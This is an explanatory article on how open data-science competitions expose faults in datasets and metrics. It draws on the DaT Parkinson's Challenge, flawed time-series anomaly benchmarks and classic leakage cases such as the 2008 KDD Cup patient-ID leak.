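# How open benchmark competitions reveal errors in datasets and metrics

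## How an open competition works

In an open benchmark competition, an organiser publishes a dataset and a scoring rule, and anyone who accepts the terms can compete for the best score. The task is to make predictions from the data, such as whether a patient's brain scan shows signs of disease. Health Data Hub's *KIT Data Challenge Sante* (2022), a French guide to running such contests in medicine, describes them as open, online and built on a large dataset, and names Kaggle as the best-known platform.

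The organiser is the person or body that supplies the data, chooses the scoring formula and runs the contest, though several bodies often share this work. An entrant is a person, a team or an AI agent that submits predictions or code. After the prizes are awarded, researchers may keep using the same data as a benchmark, a standard test for comparing methods. An error in the data can therefore misrank the entrants and later mislead people who rely on the benchmark. A fault is any error that makes scores misleading, whether it is in the data, the recorded answers, the division into training and test data, the scoring formula or the scoring program. Entrants often find faults that the organiser missed, but which ones they can find depends a good deal on what the organiser lets them see.

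### One submission, from download to final rank

The DaT Parkinson's Challenge of 2026 is a fairly typical case. Dopamine transporter (DaT) scans help doctors tell Parkinson's disease and related syndromes from other conditions, but about one scan in five is hard to interpret. The French Society of Nuclear Medicine organised the contest with Health Data Hub, France's health-data body, and the imaging platform GaelO. DrivenData, a company that runs data competitions, hosted it. The contest's home page, DrivenData's *DaT Parkinson's Challenge*, listed €25,000 in prizes (€12,500, €7,500 and €5,000) and a deadline of 16 September 2026. The contest lasted eight weeks and used more than 2,000 scans, according to the prize-giving announcement, Health Data Hub's *Remise des prix du Data Challenge Dat-Parkinson’s*. A month after the close, *Meet the winners of the DaT Parkinson's Challenge* (Daley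 and Shah, 2026) reported that 1,009 participants had joined and made 2,219 submissions.

An entrant first enrolled, accepted the rules and downloaded the training data, which consisted of labelled scans from ten French hospital centres. A label is the answer recorded for an example, and the organiser scores predictions against it. In this competition, each label was a nuclear medicine reader's classification of the scan as normal or abnormal. The reader's judgement can differ from what the patient turns out to have, so a model that detected early disease in a scan the reader had classified as normal would lose points.

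The entrant then trained a model on their own computer and packaged it with the code needed to make predictions. After testing the package locally and in a short trial run on the platform, they uploaded it as a ZIP file. DrivenData's servers ran the code on scans that no entrant had seen. For each scan, the model had to estimate the probability that the reader had called it abnormal.

A metric is the formula that turns such predictions into a score, and this contest used log loss. Write y = 1 for a scan with the label "abnormal", y = 0 for "normal", and p for the model's probability of "abnormal". The loss on one scan is

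−[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

and the score is the average over all test scans, so lower is better. A model that puts 0.99 on the recorded answer incurs a loss of 0.01 on that scan. If it puts 0.99 on the other answer, the loss is 4.6. Answering 0.5 every time gives 0.693. The metric thus rewards calibration as well as accuracy: DrivenData's *Problem description* for another contest explains to entrants that one can read a well-calibrated model's outputs directly as probabilities.

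The winning team scored 0.2532 on the hidden set of 524 scans. Second and third place scored 0.2731 and 0.2732. When scores are this close, one wrong label can matter. Suppose a normal scan is labelled "abnormal", and two models correctly classify it as normal, one with probability 0.99 and the other with 0.90. The wrong label leaves the more confident model 0.0044 worse on the final score, more than forty times the gap between second and third place.

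Organisers usually keep two sets of hidden test data. Scores on the public test set appear on a leaderboard while the contest runs, and scores on the private test set decide the final ranking. Organisers need the second set because entrants submit repeatedly and keep whatever scores best, so some of the improvement on the public set is luck or tuning to those examples. *Challenge design roadmap* (Escalante, Guyon and colleagues, 2024), a chapter of advice for organisers, recommends choosing winners on fresh data and keeping those scores secret until the end. In its rules for a 2026 contest on children's speech, DrivenData bases the quantitative result on the private leaderboard alone and warns that public scores may differ from private ones.

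Most platforms also limit how often an entrant can ask for a score. In one thread on the DaT forum, which DrivenData (2026) hosted, a user asks how the "weekly limit of three scored submissions" resets. Another thread, active on the closing day, is about how much "shake-up" to expect, competitors' slang for the change in ranks when private scores replace public ones.

Entrants use the forum to ask about rules, software and data. It is also an obvious place to report a suspected fault, but the data rules restrict what they can post. DaT entrants could not share or publish the scans or load them into tools such as ChatGPT that retain uploads, and they had to delete them after the contest unless a separate licence let them keep them. Someone who doubted a label could therefore describe the problem but not post the image. Wider inspection will have to wait until the organisers release the dataset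 as open data, which they plan to do.

The last step is the post-competition report, in which the organisers publish the results, methods and problems. Daley and Shah report that the three winning models misclassified 57, 58 and 60 of the 524 test scans, and that all three misclassified the same 41. They take this as a sign that some scans are hard, which fits the one-in-five figure. Wrong labels would produce the same pattern, so the count cannot distinguish between the two explanations. One of the winners expected follow-up diagnoses, which the contest data lacked, to help most with the scans that all of his own models got wrong.

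### Uploading predictions or uploading code

Entrants to the DaT contest submitted code rather than predictions. In the older format, entrants download the test examples without their labels, run their models on their own computers and upload a file of predictions. DrivenData ran its first code contest in November 2019, and *A peek inside DrivenData's code execution competitions* (Gibboni, 2021) gives the reasons. Everyone gets the same hardware for making predictions, the sponsor can cap running time, and the organizers know immediately that the winning code works. Entrants also cannot cheat by labelling a small test set by hand, because the test examples never leave the platform. The container that runs the code has no internet connection and cannot alter the test data.

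Organisers who hand out the test examples need other defences. In the acoustic track of DrivenData's *PREPARE Challenge*, entrants could download features computed from the test recordings, but a rule forbade adding manual annotations to them. HIPE-eval, a group that runs contests on historical texts, limited the time entrants had with the test data. In 2026 it released the training data on 19 January and the test data on 31 March, then closed the evaluation on 2 April.

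Some competitions use stricter formats. Escalante and colleagues arrange the formats in a hierarchy, in which each higher level shows entrants less and gives more to their programs instead. At the lowest level, entrants get everything except the test labels, and they upload their results. At the next level, as in the DaT contest, they upload a trained model. Above that, training also takes place on the platform, and at the top level entrants get only a starting kit and some sample data.

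Hiding the test examples from entrants makes some faults harder to find. Entrants who have the examples can check whether any also occur in the training data, whether they come from the same hospitals, or whether the order of the files follows a pattern. Entrants who upload code instead have only the training data, the documentation and a score. If the same people collected and labelled both sets in the same way, errors in the training data are a fair guide to errors in the test data. But if a fault occurs only in the test set, the organiser, who has already missed it, may be the only one able to see it.

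### Five places where a fault can sit

The examples in this table are invented.

| Place | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | The recorded answer is incorrect. | A clerk swaps two patients' reports, so a normal scan carries the label "abnormal". |
| Leakage | The data contain information about the answer that would not legitimately be available when the prediction is made. | The hospital exported its abnormal scans first, and they have the lowest file numbers. |
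| Split | The division into training and test data makes the test easier or harder than the real task. | Every training scan comes from one model of scanner and every test scan from another. |
| Metric | The formula rewards the wrong behaviour. | The score is the share of correct answers, 95 scans in 100 are normal, and a program that always answers "normal" gets 95%. |
| Scoring code | The program that computes the metric departs from the formula. | The program sorts the predictions by patient number but not the labels, and compares each prediction with a different patient's answer. |

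The scanner example illustrates distribution shift, a systematic difference between training and test data. An organiser may include shift deliberately to test whether a model works at a new hospital. Shift is a fault when it makes the scores misleading about the intended task.

Some errors fit more than one category. If one patient has scans in both the training and the test data, a model can score well by matching the patient. Many people would call that leakage, but it makes sense to classify it as a problem with the split, since the fix is to divide the data again by patient.

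Entrants need different materials to find each kind of error. They can inspect training labels in nearly any contest and reason about the metric from its published formula, but they can examine the scoring code only if the organiser releases it. PhysioNet, which runs a yearly contest on medical data, does so. In the announcement thread for its 2026 contest (PhysioNet, 2026), an entrant who had read the code asked whether it really ignored how soon a patient's cognitive decline set in, and the organisers confirmed that it did. This choice of metric may not be a fault, but the question would have been harder to ask without the code. In a discussion on Synapse, a platform that hosts biomedical contests, an entrant compared the organisers' revised scoring code with an independent implementation. The two differed by only 0.01 to 0.04. Scores were 0.05 to 0.1 lower than under the earlier code,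 which had not accounted for ties.

### What organisers check, and who counts as the finder

Organisers look for faults before launch. Escalante and colleagues advise them to run baseline methods, from simple to state-of-the-art, and confirm that the better methods score clearly higher. Organisers should also check for leakage and bias, make sure that no entrant has already had access to the test data, and test the evaluation procedure. Volunteers, who are then barred from competing, should try out the whole contest, if possible in a scaled-down dry run. Some programmes set aside months for testing. Institut Louis Bachelier's *Challenge Data 2027*, for example, schedules beta testing from September to December 2026 for contests that open in January. These are careful organisers' plans, so they don't show how much the average organiser gets done.

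Organizers also routinely check the size of the test set. For classification, Escalante and colleagues give a rule of thumb of at least 100/E test examples, where E is the winner's expected error rate. The DaT winner misclassified about 11% of the scans, so the rule would require about 920 test scans, but the contest had 524. Meeting the rule would have meant reserving nearly half of the collection for testing, so the shortfall is understandable, but it leaves more room for chance to affect the ranking.

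Baselines and dry runs are good evidence that a contest works and that its difficulty is about right, but weaker evidence that its data are sound. A baseline can get a plausible score even when a few per cent of the labels are wrong, and a leak affects baseline scores only if a baseline uses it.

A fault counts as found by entrants if a competitor identified it first, whether they reported it during the contest or afterwards, for instance in a write-up of their method. It counts as found by organisers if the organising team, the platform's staff or a tester they recruited identified it first. Researchers who use the published data later without having competed belong to neither group. Organisers have time to repair a fault found early, but one found after the deadline may already have decided the ranking.

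Some cases are hard to sort this way. An organiser might notice a suspiciously good score, read the winner's code and discover a leak. The organiser would have found the fault, but only because of the entry. The US Department of Energy has built a contest around a similar idea. In DrivenData's *The Geologic Enhanced Mapping System (GEMS) Prize Challenge*, which closed on 3 December 2026, entrants predicted where fractures in the Earth's crust lie. The organisers score each final submission twice, first against labels that experts drew up in advance and then against labels revised after experts have reviewed all the submissions to see what may need correcting. Of the $300,000 in prizes, $250,000 depends on the revised labels.

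## Why many independent attempts find faults

A few people check a contest's data before launch, and then hundreds of teams may work on it. Suppose that each team has the same probability p of noticing a particular fault, and that the teams work independently. One team misses the fault with probability 1 − p, and all n teams miss it with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance that at least one team notices it is therefore

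1 − (1 − p)^n

If each organiser or team independently has a 2% chance of noticing a fault, an illustrative figure, the chance that at least one notices it is about 10% for five organisers and 87% for 100 teams. Organisers know their data better than entrants do, so their individual chances may well be higher, but each of the five would need a one-in-three chance to match the 100 teams. Each extra team adds less than the one before, so a second hundred raises the chance only from 87% to 98%.

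### What weakens the calculation

The assumption that teams work independently is probably the least realistic. Entrants start from the same baseline code, read the same forum and use the same few software libraries. If 100 teams use only 20 distinct approaches, and teams with the same approach notice and miss the same things, then n is effectively 20 and the chance that at least one team finds the fault falls to about 33%.

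Some teams notice a fault but don't report it because it is helping them win. If only 30% of those who notice a fault report it, p drops from 0.02 to 0.006, and 100 independent teams have about a 45% chance of producing at least one report.

The chance that someone reports a fault depends on whether teams decide independently to report it. If the 100 teams have 20 approaches between them, and teams that share an approach also make the same choice about reporting, the chance is 11%, hardly better than with the five people checking before launch. If each team decides for itself, the chance is about 29%, because five teams share each approach and only one of them has to report the fault.

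Faults also differ in how visible they are. When entrants upload code and never see the test examples, a team's chance p of noticing some errors in the test set is close to zero, so adding teams barely helps. Suppose half of the faults in a dataset have p = 0.04 and the other half have p = 0. The average is still 0.02, but 100 teams can expect to notice 49% of the faults, compared with 87% if every fault had p = 0.02.

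### Competing is different from inspecting

An inspector has to guess where the mistakes might be, while an entrant trains a model to find anything in the data that predicts the label, whether or not the organiser intended it to. The organiser pays for the best score, and exploiting a fault often raises the score, so entrants have a financial reason to investigate oddities that an inspector might overlook.

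| Signal | Fault that could produce it | Harmless explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The score is far better than experts or earlier methods achieve. | Leakage, or test examples that also occur in the training data | The task is easy. |
| One input accounts for most of the model's accuracy. | The input contains the answer. | The input is a real cause or symptom. |
| Scores on held-back training data disagree with the leaderboard. | A bad split, a leak in only one of the two sets, or an error in the scoring code | The model has overfitted, or the test set is small. |
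| Many different models confidently reject the same label. | The label is wrong. | The example is hard or unusual. |

The invented hospital exported its abnormal scans first, so they have the lowest file numbers. A team trains a model that happens to use the file number as an input, and its log loss on held-back scans drops from 0.35 to 0.05. Nobody reads scans that well, so the team removes the inputs one at a time and finds that only the file number matters. A plot of the labels against the file numbers then shows the abnormal scans bunched at the low end. A surprising score and a reason to understand it were enough for the team to find the fault without first suspecting the hospital's export procedure.

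Disagreement between models and labels is harder to interpret, as with the 41 scans that all three DaT winners misclassified. Some algorithms search for suspect labels automatically, but a person still has to recheck the examples.

Entrants also have more incentive to find some faults than others. A leak raises the score of whoever finds it, so entrants look for leaks. A wrong label in the private test set lowers the score of any model that gets the example right, and no team can see the loss before the contest ends. A team can also benefit from a leak without noticing it. If the team with the file-number model had been pleased with its score and submitted, it could have won while believing that its model read scans.

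### Many eyeballs and bug bounties

Open-source programmers have long made a similar argument about software. Eric Raymond wrote that "given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", meaning that if enough people read and use a program, each error will be obvious to somebody. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) tested the idea in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* by studying bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws in their software. They collected the rewards and dates from 35 public programmes on HackerOne, a platform that hosts them.

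The number of bugs found in a programme rose slightly faster than its number of researchers. The exponent was 1.10, so a programme with twice as many researchers found about 2.1 times as many bugs. This is more than the detection formula allows, because with a fixed stock of bugs, each extra searcher should add fewer new ones than the last. Maillart and colleagues suggest that each newcomer sets off a cascade of discoveries, but it may just be that big, well-known companies have more code to search and attract more people to search it. Their regressions partly fit this second explanation, since better-known companies and those that paid more received more reports. It seems safer to conclude that large crowds find more bugs than to rely on the exponent.

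A researcher's returns within one programme fell quickly. The fitted curves imply that total reward by the tenth bug was about 25 times the reward for the first, but that the chance of getting that far was about one seventieth as high, so the expected payoff fell to roughly 35% of its starting level. Across all programmes combined, the expected payoff rose slowly, which gave researchers a good reason to move to new programmes. Researchers did move, and in the simplest regression, each new programme launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Discoveries were also concentrated early. After the initial peak, the rate declined roughly as time to the power −0.4, so the rate in week ten was about 40% of that in week one.

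Maillart and colleagues explain the falling returns by supposing that each researcher brings particular skills and habits, finds what those can reveal, and then gets stuck. They advise companies to focus on recruiting new researchers rather than keeping those who have already done well. The same reasoning applies to the 100 teams with 20 approaches. A team that works in an unfamiliar way contributes more to the search than another team using the standard method, even if it finishes near the bottom of the leaderboard.

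Bug bounties suggest that crowds can find faults, but they are weaker evidence that contest organisers will hear about those faults. A bounty programme pays for reports, whereas a contest rewards rank, which entrants can often improve without reporting anything.

### What researchers missed in the anomaly benchmarks

The history of time-series anomaly detection suggests that faults in a benchmark can go unnoticed even when many researchers use it in their papers and want high scores. A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as the demand for taxis every half hour, and an anomaly detector has to flag the stretches that depart from the usual pattern. For years, most papers tested their methods on a few public collections from Yahoo, the company Numenta, NASA and a research group whose server measurements are known as SMD.

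Wu and Keogh (2020), in *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, argued that most of the series in these collections have at least one of four flaws. The flaw they call triviality means that a single line of code can solve the problem. They set rules for this: the line could use basic operations such as a mean, a maximum or the difference between neighbouring values, but no ready-made learning algorithm. Most of the Yahoo series gave way to some version of

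|x_t − x_(t−1)| > u·m_t + c·s_t + b

Here x_t is the value at time t, and m_t and s_t are the average and standard deviation of the recent jumps between neighbouring values, taken over k points. The setting u is 0 or 1, and c and b are constants. The line flags any point where the series jumps by an unusual amount. Wu and Keogh searched for settings that worked on each series and solved 316 of the 367, or 86%. For more than half of the collection, they needed only the constant b. The real recordings were harder than the rest, and they solved 44 of those 67.

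Wu and Keogh chose the settings separately for each series, using the labels, so 86% does not measure how accurate a deployed detector would be. They acknowledge that such a detector would have to learn its settings from training data. But the published methods had a dozen or so settings of their own and did about as well on the Yahoo data. If one line of code can separate the anomalies from everything else, a high score on the same data is poor evidence for a complicated neural network.

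A dataset has unrealistic density when it contains too many anomalies. Anomalies should be rare, but in three of the NASA series, more than half of the test data lies in one continuous region marked as anomalous. Run-to-failure bias arises because engineers often stop recording when a machine breaks, which puts the anomaly near the end. A program that always flags the last point has an excellent chance of being right. It is using a shortcut, a pattern in the data that lets a program get the right answer without doing the task the benchmark should test.

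The remaining flaw is wrong labels. One Yahoo series contains two almost identical sudden drops, but only one is labeled an anomaly. In the Numenta series on New York taxi demand, the labels mark five anomalies: the marathon, Thanksgiving, Christmas, New Year's Day and a blizzard. Wu and Keogh found at least seven more events that equally deserved a label, including Independence Day and the protests after a grand jury declined to indict officers over the death of Eric Garner. They also attribute the "marathon" anomaly to the clocks going back on the same day. A detector that found the protests and the unlabeled holidays would have lost points for false alarms. Researchers had compared algorithms on this series in at least dozens of papers.

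These labels may not all be wrong, since Wu and Keogh concede that whoever labelled the data may have known things that the series do not show. The taxi labels are partly subjective, and in his 2021 talk *Irrational Exuberance*, Keogh put the number of missing anomalies at "at least five or six" rather than seven. But he also reported that the creators of some of the datasets had confirmed their errors, which is much stronger evidence than a plot that looks odd.

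The flaws were strikingly easy to see. The whole taxi series fits on a desktop screen, and Wu and Keogh write that the problems "jump out" once it is plotted, yet they knew of nobody who had pointed them out. They suspect that some researchers rarely looked at the data and just passed them to a program that returned a score. They advise treating a perfect result on these collections as a warning, since a method can agree completely with wrong labels only through error or, less plausibly, fraud. Keogh cites a paper that reported perfect scores on the taxi data.

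If 50 research groups had each had a 2% chance of noticing the taxi labels, the detection formula gives a 64% chance that at least one would have noticed. The long delay before anyone reported them is therefore not very surprising, but it suggests that each group's chance was low or that people who noticed did not publish. Incentives are a likely reason. A contestant who solves the task with one line of code wins money, but the same line is not a new method for a research paper, and showing that a benchmark is trivial undermines the author's own earlier results on it.

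In this episode, two people who set out to examine the data found what dozens of groups had missed. A higher chance of finding a fault in each attempt (p) can therefore matter more than a larger number of attempts (n).

### The 2021 KDD Cup

Wu and Keogh urged researchers to abandon the four old collections and built a replacement, the UCR Anomaly Archive, named after their university, the University of California, Riverside. They advertised for data and wrote to hundreds of research groups but received none. Keogh then made the archive's 250 series from data gathered over 20 years, with some help from students.

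Each series contains exactly one labelled anomaly, and the detector only has to locate it. For some series, a second recording confirms the label. In one series of pulse measurements, for example, a heart trace recorded at the same time shows a single abnormal beat. Most of the anomalies are artificial, according to *Is it worth it?* (2022), a comparison of six detectors on the archive. In a recording of a person with a limp, for instance, Wu and Keogh replaced one step of the right foot with a step of the left. They then tested the difficulty on volunteers, and nine out of ten could find the change by eye.

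Keogh proposed a deliberately simple scoring rule. A prediction counts as correct if it falls within the anomaly or within a margin on either side of it. The margin is 100 points or the anomaly's length, whichever is greater. If the anomaly runs from point 5,400 to point 5,600, any prediction between 5,200 and 5,800 is correct. The final score is the number of series solved.

The archive was first used publicly in the KDD Cup, the annual contest of a leading data-mining conference. According to Wu and Keogh's page for the contest, the competition opened on 15 March 2021 with prizes of $2,000, $1,000 and $500. This track had 193 teams, according to the conference's announcement, *KDD 2021 Celebrates Winning Teams of 25th Annual KDD Cup* (2021).

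There is no sign that the entrants found errors in the archive. An entrant writing as Void (2021) describes the winning method in detail in *Summary of KDD Cup2021 Time Series Anomaly Detection Competition* and mentions no wrong label, and Wu and Keogh's page records no correction. The winners instead exploited the rule that each series has one anomaly. They combined several detectors and gave more weight to those whose highest peak stood furthest above their second-highest. As Void points out, this makes sense when there is only one anomaly. It was a legitimate use of a published rule, but the method might work less well in a factory where nobody knows how many anomalies to expect.

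The entrants' silence is only weak evidence that the labels were correct, because the organisers did not publish them until 14 August, after the contest had ended. If each of the 193 independent teams had a 2% chance of noticing a fault, at least one would almost certainly have noticed it. But an entrant who saw two odd stretches in a series could not tell which of them the organisers had marked, so the chance of noticing a wrong label was probably far below 2%. Keogh had claimed only a "reasonable, but not perfect" degree of certainty for the labels.

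Liu and Paparrizos (2024) later objected in *The Elephant in the Room* that the archive marks only the most prominent anomaly in a series and overlooks other candidates. This is partly a disagreement about design, since Keogh's principles allowed real data in which the marked anomaly was the most significant "by a large margin" but not necessarily the only one. The objection still has some force, because a detector that picks out a smaller but real anomaly scores nothing for that series.

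Liu and Paparrizos also disagree that trivial series should be removed. They argue that a sophisticated detector's failure on an easy problem is worth knowing about. This seems right, but an easy series cannot show that a good method is better than a single line of code. Their benchmark, TSB-AD, has 1,070 series from 40 datasets, which four annotators checked with the help of detection algorithms.

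### The old datasets in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use the old datasets. *PATH* (2024) reported that the vast majority of papers on anomaly detection in multivariate series, which track several measurements at once, cited at least one of five popular datasets, and that all five had unrealistically many anomalies. *MSAD* (2025) used a Yahoo series as one of four examples of how the best detector changes from one dataset to another. *A Comprehensive Forecasting-Based Framework for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) ran its whole comparison on the Numenta data and gave their "continued use in recent papers" as one reason for choosing them, which suggests that a benchmark's popularity can help keep it in use.

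*Benchmarking Inductive Biases for Multivariate Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) still calls the SMD data, the two NASA collections and a set of eBay server measurements the canonical suite for industrial data, and tests on all four.

Some researchers have changed their practice. *PaAno* (2026) cites structural flaws in the common datasets as its reason for using TSB-AD. Tang, Dai and colleagues, in *Bridging Classification and Reconstruction* (KDD, August 2026), pointed to concerns about the reliability of experiments in many existing studies and tested their detector on what they considered the highest-quality datasets available. *Did We Actually Fix It?* (2026), a stress test of scoring formulas, uses the contest archive as its main data and the older collections only as a secondary check. It reports that anomalies make up a median of 0.34% of each series in the archive, against 2.1%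 to 10% in the older collections. These papers show that both practices persist, but not which is more common.

Wu and Keogh hoped their archive would play the same role as the UCR Time Series Classification Archive, an older and much-used collection from the same university. In November 2026, *Fifty-Two Shades of Pig*, an audit of the older collection, concluded that only 38 of its 128 datasets are real tasks involving time, and that about a quarter of those 38 are prone to leakage between the training and test data. In another 52, the label is not something anyone would need to predict. In one of these, GunPoint, the task is to tell whether a person is drawing a gun or only pointing a finger. The archive's curators staged the recordings with two actors in 2003.

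## Leakage found by entrants

Leaks are among the best-documented faults that entrants have found, largely because several teams won by exploiting a leak and then wrote a paper about it. The classic cases date from 2008 to 2011, when researchers were still working out what should count as a leak.

### When a feature is legitimate

Kaufman, Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2012), in *Leakage in data mining*, give leakage a formal definition. They call whatever the model has to predict the target, so in a contest it is the label. Whether information is legitimate depends on what the model is for. Write y for the target and legit{y} for everything that the model's eventual user could observe in order to infer y. A feature is one of the inputs that the model predicts from, and a feature x is free of leakage only if

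x ∈ legit{y}

The target itself is never in legit{y}, and a lightly disguised copy of it isn't either.

For forecasts, the condition becomes a rule about time. Rosset, Perlich and colleagues (2009), in *Medical Data Mining*, consider a model that predicts an outcome settled only later. Every feature must have the value it had when the model made its prediction, unaffected by anything that happened or was recorded afterwards.

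Excluding information from after the prediction date is difficult because most databases keep only the latest version of a record. Rosset and colleagues had this problem at IBM, where they were predicting which companies would buy a product. They had each company's history with IBM up to a fixed date and wanted to add the text of its website, but they could get only the current site. Companies that had already bought WebSphere, an IBM product, often mentioned it there. A model would have learned that the word "WebSphere" predicts a purchase, when the purchase had probably come first. The team deleted the obvious words by hand and acknowledged that subtler traces might remain.

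Kaufman and colleagues propose preventing leaks through what they call learn-predict separation. Whoever collects the data first tags each value with what it may legitimately be used to predict, which often means recording when the value became known. The modeller then builds the training set under two restrictions. A feature may enter an example only if it is legitimate for predicting that example's target. The whole example, including its label, may enter the training set only if it is legitimate for predicting every test target. If a hospital wants to test a model on infections in March, each March patient's features must come from the record as it stood before the infection, and the training set must exclude anyone whose outcome the hospital learned in April.

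Preprocessing the data before splitting it is a common cause of leakage, even when no feature looks suspicious. KDnuggets' *Dealing with Data Leakage* (2021) gives the example of a modeller who rescales each variable by its range in the whole dataset before dividing the data into training and test sets, so the test examples influence the training data.

Entrants can't tag data that someone else collected, so they have to detect leaks after the fact.

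### Patient numbers that predicted breast cancer

In the 2008 KDD Cup, entrants competed to detect breast cancer in mammograms. The organiser, Siemens Medical Solutions, supplied training data on 1,712 patients, of whom 118 had cancer. Siemens's software had marked 102,294 suspicious spots in the images and described each with 117 numbers, whose meaning the organiser did not explain. In the main task, entrants ranked the spots by how likely they were to be malignant.

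The data also included a patient ID, which should have been meaningless. Rosset and colleagues, who won the contest, found that the IDs fell into separate ranges with very different rates of cancer. The last two rows of this table split their highest range where the cancers stop.

| Patient ID | Patients | Share with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 20,000 | 254 | 36% |
| 100,000 to 500,000 | 414 | 1% |
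| 4,000,000 to 4,870,000 | 21 | 86% (18 patients) |
| Above 4,870,000 | 1,023 | 0% |

Researchers often measure such a pattern by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Ranking the training patients by these four ID ranges alone, without the mammograms, gives an AUC of about 0.95. That figure is somewhat inflated because the team chose the ranges after seeing the labels, but Rosset and colleagues report that the pattern also held in the test data.

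They credit the discovery to exploratory analysis, which means plotting and examining the data with few preconceptions about it. Perlich later described it as more of an accident. In an interview on the Data Skeptic episode *Predictive Models on Random Data*, Perlich recalled that the team was trying to understand the data better when it noticed that adding the ID improved the model's performance by "easily thirty percent". That figure is only a rough guide, because Perlich was speaking from memory and misremembered the number of features.

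The official metric measured the share of cancer patients whom a ranking would catch at between 0.2 and 0.3 false alarms per image, the range a radiologist was assumed to tolerate. A perfect score was 0.1. The winners scored 0.0933 and the runner-up 0.089, which means they caught on average about 93% and 89% of the patients with cancer. The leak may not account for the whole gap, because the winners had also worked out how to reorder their predictions to suit the metric. But in their first report on the contest, Perlich, Swirszcz and Rosset listed the patient identifier first among the most important components.

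The team included the ID among its features and won both of the contest's tasks. It guessed that Siemens had pooled patients from different institutions, perhaps a screening centre where few people had cancer and a treatment centre where many did. The organisers later explained that they had combined examples from different time periods to get more cancer cases.

Deleting the ID column might not have fixed the problem. Perlich pointed out in the interview that imaging machines are calibrated differently, so an image's average grey level can indicate where it came from. A model without the ID could still have learned to recognise the source and used that to predict cancer, and the problem would have been harder to notice.

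### A small example with two clinics

For example, an organiser might combine the records of a screening clinic and a cancer ward and number the patients in the order the files arrive.

| Source | Record numbers | Patients | With cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening clinic | 1 to 800 | 800 | 8 |
| Cancer ward | 801 to 1,000 | 200 | 100 |

Overall, 10.8% of the patients have cancer. A model that knows only this predicts 0.108 for everyone, and its log loss is 0.34. A model that also sees the record number can learn a single rule, which is to predict 0.01 up to number 800 and 0.5 above it. Its log loss is

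0.8 × 0.056 + 0.2 × 0.693 ≈ 0.18

and its AUC is 0.91. It has no medical information.

Holding back some of the data does not expose the problem if the organiser picks the test patients at random from all 1,000, because their numbers follow the same pattern and the rule works as well on them as on the training patients. Leakage differs in this way from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training data and then does badly on the test set.

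The model predicts poorly when someone uses it elsewhere. Suppose a second screening clinic joins, its patient numbers start at 1,001, and 1% of its patients have cancer. The model gives each of them a 50% chance of cancer. Its log loss rises to 0.69, whereas predicting 1% for everyone would have given 0.056.

An entrant can catch this leak by scoring the model separately on each source. The record number has an AUC of 0.5 among both the screening patients and the ward patients when each group is scored separately, so all of its predictive power comes from telling the two sources apart. This check requires knowing each patient's source, which the KDD Cup entrants had to infer.

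### Pneumonia and the empty records

The same team won another medical contest in 2008, run by the data-mining section of INFORMS, a professional society for operations research. Entrants had to identify hospital records of patients who had caught pneumonia during their stay. The diagnosis appeared in three of the four data tables supplied, so the organisers tried to hide it by deleting the pneumonia codes, but they left everything else in place.

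Entrants could identify some of the records from which the organisers had deleted a pneumonia code. Each hospital record had four fields for diagnosis codes and an indicator of whether it concerned a medical condition or something else, such as a bill. If the indicator showed a condition but all four fields were empty, the deleted code must have been the only diagnosis. Rosset and colleagues report that every such record in the test data was a positive.

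Rosset and colleagues estimate that this leak alone had an AUC of 0.84. Their winning entry scored 0.88 and the runner-up 0.83, so a model using only the leak would have beaten every other team. The runner-up may well have benefited from it too, because an entrant could use this leak unknowingly. When Rosset and colleagues left out the feature they had built to exploit it, their software, which constructs features automatically, still scored 0.88, and they concluded that it had probably picked up the leak some other way.

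Perlich told a similar story about research at Amazon, where a model was meant to find customers who might buy jewellery. It predicted that the most likely buyers were people who had spent nothing in any other category. The database included only people who had bought something, so these customers must have bought jewellery.

Rosset and colleagues also mention leakage in the KDD Cups of 2000 and 2007. In 2000, the organisers left internal testing patterns in the data. In 2007, the way they prepared the data for one task gave away information about the other task.

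### How to notice a leak

Rosset and colleagues recommend exploratory analysis, critical examination of results and early trials in realistic conditions. Exploratory analysis revealed both leaks in the 2008 contests. It works best when people look at columns they would normally leave out of a model. Perlich argued that the team could prove something was wrong with the breast cancer data only because it had been bold enough to include the ID.

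Examining results critically means deciding in advance how good a reasonable model could be and investigating any that is much better or worse. In the pneumonia data, a logistic regression that treated the number of diagnosis codes as a quantity had an AUC of 0.80. When the team treated it as a set of categories, so that zero codes, one code and two codes could each have their own effect, the AUC rose to 0.88. Such a large gain from so small a change is suspicious. It also implied that the risk of pneumonia didn't simply rise or fall with the number of codes, because patients with none were at high risk, which makes little medical sense unless someone has deleted codes.

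A realistic trial runs the model on new data as they arrive and compares the results with expectations. This is probably the most reliable of the three, because a leak introduced while preparing an old dataset usually won't appear in live data. Entrants can rarely run such a trial, because they have only the organiser's dataset. But they can ask how a hospital would use the model and which fields would be filled in by then. In the pneumonia contest, entrants who asked this would have found the problem with the diagnosis codes.

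None of these methods is sure to find every leak. Rosset and colleagues were "by no means certain" that they had found them all in the two contests they won.

### Stock prices from the future

Two years later, INFORMS ran a contest on Kaggle with a leak that was much easier to see. Entrants had to predict whether a stock's price would be higher or lower in 60 minutes. The contest's chair, Duclos-Gosselin (2010), said that the methods "could have a big impact on the finance industry". According to KDnuggets' *Predicting stock price movements (over 60 minutes)* (2010), entrants had 609 explanatory variables, most recorded every five minutes, and submitted 147 solutions.

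The organisers had hidden the name of the target stock and removed its price from the test set. But Kaufman and colleagues explain that the organisers left in the later values of the other variables. An entrant predicting how the stock would move between 9:30 and 10:30 could see similar companies' share prices at 10:30. Since shares in the same industry tend to move together, these prices revealed much of the answer. Entrants could also identify the stock by comparing the data with public price records.

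The scores should have been a warning. In the interview, Perlich gave the rule of thumb that anyone whose stock-market model has an AUC above 0.55 should assume something is wrong. Kaufman and colleagues report that about 30 groups scored above 0.9 and the best above 0.99. One entrant's blog post, IEOR Tools' *INFORMS Data Mining Competition leaders used Open Source software* (2010), says that most of the leaders had used future information, and treats this as one of the lessons of the contest rather than a scandal.

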